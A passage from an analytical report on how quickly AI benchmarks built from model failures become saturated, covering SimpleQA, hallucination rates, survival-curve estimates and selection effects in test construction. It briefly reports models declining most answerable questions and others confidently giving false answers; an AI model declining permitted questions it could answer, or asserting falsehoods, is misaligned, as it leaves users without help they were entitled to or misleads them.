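| February 2026 | ERNIE 5.0 | SimpleQA | 74.0% |

Google DeepMind reported the December score for its own model in *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). The last score, for ERNIE, comes from Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, which does not mention search. The same list gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 54%, in line with that model's results without search, so the ERNIE score is probably comparable. Haas and colleagues report that models with search answer SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly.

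How often a model declines to answer also affects these scores. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty, and the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Accuracy scores measured with and without this instruction are not comparable.

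SimpleQA has no human baseline under the same conditions as the models, because the third checker could consult sources. If the checker's 94.4% is used instead, the gap rule requires a score of 89.2%. ERNIE 5.0 had closed about 61% of the gap by February 2026, so SimpleQA lasted at least 15 months. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually trained models, still included the cleaned version among its factuality tests in August 2026. Newer models may have passed the threshold, but no known score has, so SimpleQA remains an open case.

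### Whether confident errors have declined

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and restraint separately. An automated agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software, and the team tested them on frontier models to ensure they were hard. Models take the test without tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident.

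With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a questions not attempted, the three scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

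Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the latest results. The table adds some values calculated from the published ones, marked "about".

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (late 2026) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
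| Gemini 4 Carbon (late 2026) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

False answers have become much less common overall, even though the organisers removed saturated questions in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores. But greater accuracy has not always made models more likely to decline a question instead of answering it wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, and its false answers are rarer mainly because it answers more questions correctly. When it doesn't get a question right, it still gives a false answer about as often as Grok 4 did a year earlier.

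Google's recent models show that models can also get better at withholding wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's progress on a broader index to fewer hallucinations. Its net score is no higher than Fable's 46, which implies an accuracy of at most about 48%. It may therefore have declined some questions it would have answered correctly.

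Developers can also train models directly to hold back instead of guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On questions that almost no training method enabled the models to answer, its method produced very few false answers, while other methods produced many.

### Recall and reasoning over the same months

GPQA, a graduate-level science test, allows a comparison between recall and reasoning. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, GPT-4o scored 53.6% on it and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 91.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so correcting for guesses, as with BIG-Bench Hard's two-answer tasks, turns an accuracy of a into (4a − 1)/3. GPT-4o's corrected score is 38%, the same as its SimpleQA score. By February 2026, the best scores were about 88% on GPQA (corrected) and 74% on SimpleQA, gains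 of 50 and 36 points. ARC-AGI-2 went from 3% to saturation within 11 months of that period. Recall therefore improved more slowly than reasoning, but still substantially.

A common explanation is that recall depends on what a model stored during training, while reasoning also improves when the model thinks for longer. Several results support this. The reasoning model o1-mini did no better on SimpleQA than GPT-4o-mini. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis measured 56% accuracy for GPT-5.5 at its second-highest reasoning setting and 57% at the highest. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 was among the ten most accurate models even with minimal reasoning.

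Other results fit less well. On SimpleQA Verified, o3 scored 51.6% and GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, scored 39.8%. Only 3.7% of the questions require reasoning, so those questions cannot account for most of o3's lead. It may have stored more facts, or it may have used its reasoning to recall related facts before answering. Comparing two different models cannot show which explanation is right.

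A model may also lack "stored knowledge" of a fact that was in its training data. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia, so models had probably encountered most of the answers but not retained them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another recall test, FACTS Parametric, that uses only facts found in Wikipedia and keeps questions that models find hard. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can retain or retrieve more of these facts without search.

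The explanation fits SimpleQA reasonably well but not TruthfulQA. GPT-3's errors on TruthfulQA came from repeating popular beliefs, and a change in training corrected many of them. A forecaster should therefore ask why a model gives a false answer before choosing past cases for comparison.

### Case records

| Entry | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2021 | October 2024; cleaned version September 2025 |
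| Best score at release | 58% true answers (GPT-3, also the filter model) | 42.7% (o1-preview); cleaned version 55.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Human baseline | 94% true answers (one person with internet access) | none without sources; 94.4% with sources as a substitute |
| Gap rule | provisionally January 2025, 40 months, by expert judgement on the two-option version | open, at least 15 months (89.2% needed) |
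| Human-baseline rule | no confirmed date | open, at least 15 months (substitute baseline) |
| Separation rule | too few comparable scores | not met: index under 0.001, from incomplete scores |
| Test conditions | prompted, no solved examples; open answers or multiple choice | prompted, short open answers, no search |
| Best known score | 80.8% on the first multiple-choice version (by November 2024) | 74.0% (ERNIE 5.0, February 2026); cleaned version 72.1% (Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025) |

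## The intervals compared: have they become shorter?

In the ARC-AGI series, the interval fell from 61 months to 10 and then to 5. Many researchers describe a similar general trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that tests meant to be challenging for years are "saturated in months". Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* puts the lifespan of most benchmarks at months and that of very good ones at a year or two. The other failure sets are compatible with this trend, but they are too few, and too many are not yet saturated, to establish it.

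Even the AI Index's example, a 30-point gain in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, shows fast progress but not saturation. The report also describes tasks on which models were far behind people in early 2026. On ClockBench, the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

### The intervals under each stopping rule

The table gives intervals in months for prompted models. "Open" means no published score meets the rule, and the number after it is the minimum interval. "No date" means there is no human baseline or there are too few comparable scores.

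| Set | Release | Gap rule | Human-baseline rule | Separation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 46 | open, at least 46 | no date |
| ANLI | October 2019 | open, at least 55 | open, at least 55 | open |
| WinoGrande | November 2019 | open, at least 52 | open, at least 52 | open |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 61 | at most 79 | at most 80 |
| TruthfulQA | September 2021 | 40 (provisional) | no date | open |
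| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | 20 | open, at least 20 | open |
| SimpleQA | October 2024 | open, at least 15 | open, at least 15 | open |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | open, at least 15 | no date | open |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | February 2025 | no date | no date | open |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 10 | 10 to 11 | at most 17 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 5 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

Several entries depend on choices made for individual sets. The entries for ANLI, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam use substitute baselines, the one for BIG-Bench Hard uses the best rater's score on each task, and the one for ARC-AGI-3 uses the harness that preserves a model's reasoning. The separation entry for TruthfulQA comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who calculated a saturation index of 0.55, below the required 0.7.

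Only the ARC-AGI sets have dates under the human-baseline and separation rules, so any trend in those columns comes from a single series. The gap rule gives six dates from four series, so it is the only rule worth testing for a trend.

For fine-tuned models, by contrast, the intervals became longer. These models saturated SWAG in 2 months in 2018, the oldest and shortest interval of all, but took 22 months for HellaSwag and 27 for WinoGrande. A list that mixes the two kinds of model can show almost any trend, depending on which test sets it includes.

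### One scale for different tests

A rise of ten points means little on one test and a great deal on another. The scale that Kiela and colleagues used for their chart corrects for this by dividing by the size of the initial gap. Contextual AI gives the formula in its 2023 update of the chart:

normalised score = (score − human) / |start − human|

Here "start" is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so every curve begins at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches people. GPT-4's 87.5% on WinoGrande becomes −0.44, because it closed just over half of the initial 14.9-point gap. The same score on HellaSwag would become −0.17, because it would close about five sixths of the initial 48.3-point gap.

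The AI Index uses a simpler scale, the model's score as a percentage of the human score. This makes models look better than they are on tests with few answer options. Guessing on WinoGrande scores 50%, which is 53% of the human baseline.

On the 2021 chart, older benchmarks took decades to go from −1 to 0, and newer ones took a few years. GLUE, the collection of language tests, saturated within a year, although its makers had judged it beyond the methods of 2018. Contextual AI's update adds that models saturated its replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster, though it was meant to last longer.

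But the update found slightly less steep curves for the next group of benchmarks, which included HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. It attributed this to harder tests and to the switch from fine-tuning to prompts with few or no examples. At that point, BIG-Bench Hard was the only set on which models had made relatively little progress towards the human score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the gap rule on it the following year.

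The chart is good evidence that progress in the late 2010s was much faster than in earlier decades. It is weaker evidence about failure sets because it covers popular benchmarks, and a benchmark may be popular partly because models are making progress on it. Sets built with a filter model also start with low scores, which makes the first rise steep, as with RoBERTa's early result on HellaSwag.

### Why recent sets make intervals look shorter

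Under the gap rule, the intervals for the six closed cases seem to show a clear decline. Apart from HellaSwag, which had a shorter interval than the slightly newer ARC-AGI-1, each set lasted less time than the one before.

However, a set released in March 2026 can't have an interval of 20 months yet. If it saturated by December 2026, it did so within about eight months. A list of saturated sets therefore includes recent sets only if they saturated quickly, but also includes older sets that took longer, an effect statisticians call right truncation.

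The effect can make intervals appear to shorten when they haven't. Suppose that every January from 2019 to 2025, researchers release two sets, one that will last 12 months and one that will last 48, so the average interval is always 30 months. In December 2026, someone lists all the sets that have saturated. For release years up to 2022, the list includes both sets, and the average is 30 months. From 2023 onwards, it includes only the 12-month sets, because the 48-month sets are still unsaturated, and the average falls to 12 months.

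The actual cases can be compared with the longest interval each could have had by early December 2026:

| Set | Interval in months | Longest possible | Share of the longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 46 | 90 | 51% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 61 | 85 | 72% |
| TruthfulQA | 40 | 63 | 63% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 5 | 8 | 63% |

The intervals fall by a factor of about ten, but the shares in the last column show no trend. Selecting only saturated sets could produce much the same pattern even if intervals had not changed. Real shortening could produce it too, so the closed cases alone cannot show whether intervals have become shorter.

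### A survival curve that counts the open cases

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know that those patients survived for at least a certain time, and they use that information instead of discarding it. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, named after two statisticians. For test sets, it estimates the share S(t) that are still unsaturated at age t:

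S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all saturation ages tᵢ up to t

In this formula, nᵢ is the number of sets still under observation and unsaturated just before age tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that saturate at that age. An open case counts in nᵢ until its last known score, then leaves the calculation without being counted as saturated.

Ten sets have an entry under the gap rule. BIG-Bench Extra Hard drops out because it has no human baseline.

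| Age in months | What happens | Sets under observation | Share still unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ARC-AGI-3 saturates | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 10 | ARC-AGI-2 saturates | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 15 | records end for SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam | 8 | 80% |
| 20 | BIG-Bench Hard saturates | 6 | 80% × 5/6 = 67% |
| 40 | TruthfulQA saturates | 5 | 67% × 4/5 = 53% |
| 46 | HellaSwag saturates | 4 | 53% × 3/4 = 40% |
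| 52 and 55 | records end for WinoGrande and ANLI | 3, then 2 | 40% |
| 61 | ARC-AGI-1 saturates | 1 | 0% |

The estimated median interval is 46 months, the point where the curve drops below 50%. The median of the six closed cases alone is 30 months, so leaving out the open cases would lower the estimate by about a third.

The final drop to 0% is not meaningful, because only one set was left under observation. If Grok 4.7 counts as a frontier model, ANLI lasted at least 85 months and the curve ends at 20% instead.

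The estimate also depends on why developers stopped reporting scores, which is mostly unknown. At one extreme, if all four open sets saturated right after their last known score, five of the ten sets would have saturated by 20 months and the sixth at 40, so the median would be about 30 months. At the other, if none of the four has saturated even now, the median would stay at 46 months, and 28% of sets would last longer than 61 months.

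With ten sets, the margin of error is also wide. The standard error of a point on the curve is

SE = S(t) × √( Σ dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)) )

At two years, this gives 67% × √(1/90 + 1/72 + 1/30), or 16 percentage points. A 95% interval for the share of sets that survive two years therefore runs from about 35% to 98%, which is too wide to rule out much.

### Older and newer sets at the same age

A single curve shows the typical interval, but finding out whether that interval has changed requires comparing older and newer sets at the same age. Fifteen months is the best age to use, because every set in the curve either saturated before then or has been tracked for at least that long.

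None of the six sets from 2019 to 2022 saturated within 15 months, but two of the four sets from 2024 to 2026 did. This comparison avoids the truncation problem because it also counts sets that did not saturate.

The difference could still be luck. There are 45 ways to pick two sets out of ten, and in 6 of them both belong to the newer group. If release date made no difference, both early saturations would fall in the newer group 13% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not enough to conclude that intervals have become shorter.

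Both of the early saturations were ARC-AGI sets, which weakens the evidence further. The same organisation made them to test much the same ability, and the same advance in reasoning could have led models to saturate both. If they are counted as a single observation, the probability of it falling in the newer group by chance is one in three. The choice of baseline for BIG-Bench Hard matters just as much. If the baseline is the average rater, the set saturated on the day of its release, which adds an early saturation to the older group. The probability of at least two of the three early saturations falling in the newer group by chance is then also 33%.

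The intervals really did shorten within the ARC-AGI series. The table includes all three versions regardless of how quickly they saturated, so selection for speed doesn't explain the decline. Differences in the human baselines don't explain it either. If ARC-AGI-2's baseline were a perfect score, its interval would be at most 20 months instead of 10, and 20 months is still only a third of ARC-AGI-1's interval. A lower baseline for ARC-AGI-1, such as the 64% that online workers averaged, would not change its saturation date, because language models jumped past all these thresholds in December 2024.

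What happened to one series may not apply to the others. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which rely much more on knowledge than ARC-AGI-2 does, came out within a few months of it and lasted longer.

### Thousands of benchmarks up to 2022

Larger samples exist, although none consists only of failure sets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks in language processing and computer vision. Its data came from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of benchmark results.

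About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time, so their progress could not be traced. For the rest, the researchers kept only records with at least five successive best results spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. A self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups items by similarity, sorted the curves by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
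|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat period, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The third shape, a long flat period followed by a burst, matters most for failure sets. More than a fifth of the curves had this shape, years before reasoning models existed. ARC-AGI-1's four flat years and sudden rise therefore fit an existing pattern, and a long period without progress has never been strong evidence that the stall would continue.

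The second group should not be read as a count of saturated benchmarks. Ott and colleagues point out that a curve may level off because models have reached the ceiling, because the methods of the time could go no further or because researchers lost interest. Their data do not separate these causes. To compare the size of individual jumps, they also used a scale without a human baseline:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

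A is the first result, M is the best so far, and Rᵢ is the i-th record. The improvements for any benchmark add up to 1, even if the best model still scores far below humans. Kiela and colleagues' scale would show that shortfall, but few of the 3,765 benchmarks have the human score it requires.

The study found that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation, but it did not measure intervals or compare them by release year. Its selection rule would also make such a comparison difficult, because the curves exclude any benchmark whose last record came within a year of its first result, and those benchmarks are needed to tell whether intervals have shortened.

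Ott and colleagues also found that researchers' attention was spread very unevenly across benchmarks. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. From 2019 on, large numbers of benchmarks had no new records or no new results. ANLI and WinoGrande are therefore typical in that their published results end without showing clearly whether models saturated them.

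### Sixty language benchmarks in 2026

Akhtar and colleagues grouped their 60 benchmarks by age. Of those less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average saturation index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. The trend with age was not statistically significant.

The researchers interpret the slightly higher saturation of older benchmarks as a sign that benchmarks saturate with exposure, as developers keep optimising for the same fixed target. The small size of the gap is better evidence on whether newer benchmarks saturate faster. Older benchmarks have had at least three more years to saturate, so they should be far ahead if the pace had stayed the same.

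A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that each unsaturated benchmark has the same chance λ of saturating every month, regardless of when it came out. The share that has saturated by age t is then

share = 1 − e^(−λt)

If 54.5% of benchmarks have saturated by 60 months, the saturation rate λ must be about 1.3% a month. At that rate, at most 27% would saturate in their first 24 months. The actual figure was 42.9%, which suggests newer benchmarks saturate faster.

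There are at least two other explanations. To be included, most of the 60 benchmarks had to appear in five or more developers' reports from 2022 to 2025, and all of them needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Old benchmarks that had saturated and fallen out of use would have been excluded, which makes past saturation look slower than it was. The 16-point gap could also be due to chance, because the standard error of the 42.9% is 11 points if each age group has about 20 benchmarks. Even so, this is the best evidence for a general shortening in any of the larger samples.

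#### Test size and private answers

Apart from age, the most consistent predictor of saturation was the number of test items; larger sets were less saturated. Some of this follows from the formula, because the same scores produce a lower index on a larger set. For example, a best score of 98% and a fifth-best of 95% give an index of 0.65 with 1,000 items but 0.87 with 100.

Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping test answers private and concluded that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a comparison this small can miss a large benefit. Even if secrecy halved the saturation rate from 48% to 24%, a sample of four would include two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time.

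Private test sets may also be worthwhile because they can give more trustworthy scores, even if they last no longer. ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles, for example, kept memorised solutions out of the results but did not prevent saturation. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40% in September 2026 to stop developers from gaming the results.

#### The sets that were supposed to resist

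Akhtar and colleagues suggest that benchmarks made by experts may take longer to saturate, and they give ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples. BIG-Bench Hard is a poor example because its leaderboard is outdated. Their judgement on ARC-AGI was reasonable when they collected their data, but later scores contradicted it within months. ARC-AGI-1 met the separation rule by July 2026, and both of its successors had met it by November.

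Humanity's Last Exam is a better example. The researchers put its index at 0.22, with the five best models spread over 11.4 points, and it is not yet saturated. But it had been public for only about a year at the time, so the result is weak evidence that it can withstand longer exposure.

A high index without mastery, as on LiveBench, seems to be common in writing tests. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, combined these data with results from seven writing benchmarks. Six of the seven had a high index, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks, by contrast, all had near-perfect top scores. Majumdar attributes the difference to subjective judgements in writing, which training cannot make predictable. Such sets may stop separating models soon after release. Counting them as saturated would then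 shorten the average interval even if models had not become more capable.

### Faster progress since September 2024

If intervals have become shorter, a likely cause is that models have improved faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

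The index rests on a model that Epoch AI introduced in its "Rosetta Stone" paper. It places the capability C of an AI model and the difficulty D of a benchmark on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the frontier improves by v points a year, the interval in years is

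interval = (C at saturation − C at release) / v

The interval therefore depends on both how much models have to improve and how fast they improve. A set that takes 21 index points to saturate would last 42 months at the earlier rate and 18 months at the later one. The faster rate shortens the interval by 57% for any given starting distance.

Test makers can offset this by writing harder sets. Epoch AI found that benchmark difficulty had risen along with model capability. Intervals shorten only if test makers don't widen the initial gap between a set's difficulty and models' capability as quickly as model progress speeds up.

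The estimated increase in speed could explain a substantial shortening, but not all of the decline in the ARC-AGI series. Cutting ARC-AGI-1's 61 months by 57% leaves 26, well above the 10 and 5 months of its successors. Those two sets probably also started closer to the abilities of the models then available, even though scores at release were near zero each time. In the formula, scores hardly change while capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI warns that this makes the difficulty of new benchmarks hard to estimate and easy to overstate.

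There are three reasons to be cautious about the cause. The index consists of benchmark results, so a faster rise in the index and faster saturation are partly the same observation. The 14-point figure also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning from other improvements, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Finally, the slower trend begins with GPT-4, so it doesn't cover the years that make up most of the recorded intervals for HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ANLI and ARC-AGI-1.

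### GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath

If faster progress is the cause, hard tests not built from model failures should also saturate quickly. GPQA Diamond, a selection of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, came out in November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 38.8%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA's staying power remarkable but judges it clearly saturated by May 2026, 30 months after release. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index on 4 September 2026, at 34 months, because it was saturated.

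Other stopping rules give earlier dates. In data from late 2025, Akhtar and colleagues list five models with scores between 82.9% and 87.7%, well above the 65% that specialists scored on GPQA as a whole. Those scores give a saturation index of about 0.8. But scores kept rising, to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so models still had some room to improve when the top ones first became hard to tell apart.

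FrontierMath is much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes problems written by expert mathematicians that typically take a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. Even so, models had reached 94% by September 2026. Under the flat 90% threshold, FrontierMath lasted about 22 months from its announcement in November 2024.

Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Existing models thus came closer to saturating the test without being changed.

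The errors may also have made the 90% threshold unreachable before June. If only a quarter of the faulty problems had wrong official answers, a perfect solver would have scored just under 90% on the old version. The 22-month interval therefore depends on when Epoch AI finished its audit as well as on when models could solve the problems. Scores from before and after the update should not be plotted on the same curve.

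These two sets lasted 22 to 34 months, in the same range as failure sets from the same years. BIG-Bench Hard lasted 20 months, ARC-AGI-2 lasted 10, and SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam have lasted at least 15. Choosing questions because current models fail them has not obviously made test sets last longer, even compared with GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4 could already answer more than a third of the questions correctly.

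## Can these intervals predict how long a new failure will last?

Using past intervals to estimate how long a new failure will last is an example of reference class forecasting. The forecaster starts with the spread of past outcomes, then adjusts for what is special about the new case. A builder planning a school, for example, would look up how long the last twenty schools took to build before considering the site. The method helps because people who study a single case closely tend to find reasons why it will be different.

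For AI failures, the argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier models have repeatedly failed tests that people passed, and later models overcame most of those failures within a few years.
2. A newly reported failure resembles the earlier ones.
3. The new failure will therefore probably last about as long as they did.

Six of the ten sets in the survival curve saturated, which partly supports the first premise. The available scores for the other four end before saturation. But a failure set may exaggerate the failure it was built from, and models may saturate a set while they still have the weakness it was built to test. The second premise is also open to doubt, because a failure in everyday work may have little in common with a published test.

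### What selection does to the first scores

Suppose a test maker has a pool of 1,000 questions that people find easy. A model answers 800 of them correctly 85% of the time and the other 200 only 10% of the time. Its expected score is

0.85 × 800 + 0.10 × 200 = 700 correct answers, or 70%

The maker keeps only the 300 questions that the model is expected to miss, 120 from the easy group and 180 from the hard group. The model scores 0% on this set by definition. A second model is equally good at both groups, but its errors are independent, so it is no more likely to slip on a question because the first model did. Its expected score on the kept questions is

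0.85 × 120 + 0.10 × 180 = 120 correct answers, or 40%

A chart of the two results would show a rise from 0% to 40% even though the second model was no better than the first. The first model would also score about 40% on a second attempt if its slips were random. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Real models make overlapping errors, so the effect is usually smaller. A second model that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would also score 0%. But the effect can be large. Humanity's First Exam accepted a seed prompt after a single error in twenty attempts, so many of its recorded failures were probably occasional slips.

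Selection distorts early gains much more than it distorts the time to saturation. Hard questions make up 20% of the pool but 60% of the kept set. To score 90% on the 300 kept questions, a model needs 270 correct answers. Even if it gets all 120 easy questions right, it must also answer 150 of the 180 hard ones. That is 83%, compared with the original model's 10% on hard questions, so reaching saturation takes real progress. Forecasters can therefore use past intervals, but they shouldn't extrapolate from a new model's quick first gains on a set that another model filtered.

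### How selection concentrates label errors

The same selection raises the share of label errors. Suppose that 2% of the pool, or 20 questions, have a wrong official answer, and that the model never gives that answer. All 20 then count as failures. The model also misses 30% of the other 980 questions, which is 294. The kept set has 314 questions, and 6.4% of them have wrong official answers.

If e is the share of faulty questions in the pool and a is the filter model's accuracy on the sound ones, then

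faulty share of the kept set = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

A more accurate filter model makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer real failures among the faulty questions. With 2% faulty questions in the pool, the results are:

| Filter model's accuracy on sound questions | Faulty share of the kept set |
|---|---|
| 70% | 6% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 98% | 51% |

Faulty questions were thus a smaller risk in 2019, when filter models made many real mistakes, than they are now. An error rate of two per cent is also optimistic for many pools. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. If a maker used a model that was 70% accurate to filter a pool with that error rate, about 19% of the kept questions would be faulty.

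The formula assumes that nobody checks the questions after filtering. Most makers do check, but the audits of Humanity's Last Exam still found many disputed answers. Because label errors delay saturation, some of the long recorded intervals may overstate how long the failure itself lasted.

### Whether filtered sets rank models fairly

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how much the choice of filter model matters. They used 18 models to run AfLite, the filter behind WinoGrande, on the test questions of four existing sets, two on natural language inference and two on common sense. They then tested fine-tuned versions of all 18 models on each filtered set.

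Stronger filter models produced sets that were harder for nearly all the models. On MNLI, one of the inference sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The filtered sets were therefore hard for other models as well as the filter model, which supports using such sets to study failures that models share.

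The rankings were much less reliable. The order of the models changed with the filter, and when the filter used the same underlying model, most models dropped several places and none rose. Phang and colleagues' partial explanation is that when only very hard questions remain, all models score close to chance, so a few lucky answers can change the order. Their smaller check on ANLI also found that filtering disadvantaged the filter model more than the others.

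They also found signs of the label problem. Five crowd workers had labelled each inference question. The workers agreed less often on the questions that survived a stronger filter, and much more often on those that AfLite deleted in its first round. Low agreement can mean that a label is wrong or that a question is ambiguous or difficult, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

The largest of the 18 models had 1.5 billion parameters, and all were fine-tuned, so the size of these effects may differ for today's prompted models. But the ranking problem is still a reason to prefer the gap rule for forecasts about filtered sets, because the filter can change the distance between the top models. The separation rule depends on that distance, while the gap rule requires only one model with a high score.

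### Mastered sets and surviving weaknesses

A model may do well on a test set and still fail at new questions of the same kind. BERT scored over 86% on SWAG but 47.3% on HellaSwag, which tests the same kind of choice. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and a month later it scored 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

If each successor tests the same weakness as the original set, the weakness lasts until models saturate the newest successor:

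| Series | Interval of the first set | Time from the first release until the last set saturated |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG and HellaSwag (fine-tuned models) | 2 months | 31 months |
| BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 20 months | open, at least 28 months |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3 | 61 months | 82 months |

In all three series, the weakness outlasted the first set. However, makers usually build a successor because they think the weakness remains. The table leaves out any weakness that was gone by the time models saturated its first set, so it overstates how often weaknesses survive.

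Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, saw the same pattern in a wider sample. They collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models, and counted a benchmark as passed when any of those models reached 80%. Models had passed 27. Of the other 25, 60% came out in 2025 and 32% in 2024. Deveci and Ataman expected models to pass many of these within one or two years, but doubted that this would demonstrate reasoning. Because scores tend to drop when a harder benchmark arrives, they suggest that high scores reflect a test's design and models' earlier exposure to it more than mastery of reasoning.

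Selection is a simpler explanation for many of these drops. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, for example, set its difficulty by its reference models' failures, so those models had to score low, whatever they had learned from the old set. If a model has mastered 95% of a type of problem and someone builds a new set from the remaining 5%, the model will seem to have learned nothing.

A fairer test changes the questions without selecting those that models get wrong. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They took 100 questions from each of six sets, ranging from judging film reviews to graduate-level science, and gave nine models 24 versions of every question. The versions differed in wording, in the solved examples or in small disturbances such as random characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if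 it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

Robustness rose almost in step with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variation. On the film reviews, models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers for 81% to 94% of the reviews. A model with 96% accuracy and purely random errors would be right all 24 times on only

0.96²⁴ ≈ 38% of the questions

The models' errors were therefore concentrated on a small number of questions, and their answers to the rest were stable.

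This may explain why rewording lowered models' scores so much in the WinoWhat study. None of those models had scored above 78% on the original puzzles, so they had not mastered the task. Models with similar accuracy can still differ in robustness, though. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

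Mastery of a test set is good evidence that a model can handle the same questions in other words, but much weaker evidence that it can handle harder questions or a new format, as the step from ARC-AGI-2's puzzles to ARC-AGI-3's games illustrates. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue more broadly that older, saturated tasks are probably ready for practical use. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they tested rewordings of the same questions, and a model can give the same wrong answer to every rewording. They also tested no closed models, which most often set the saturation dates.

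### Tasks that a program can mark

Every set in the reference class has a fixed scoring rule, and nearly all have official answers. Developers can train a model on thousands of similar tasks, mark its answers automatically and reward the correct ones. This is harder when nobody can specify in advance what a good result looks like.

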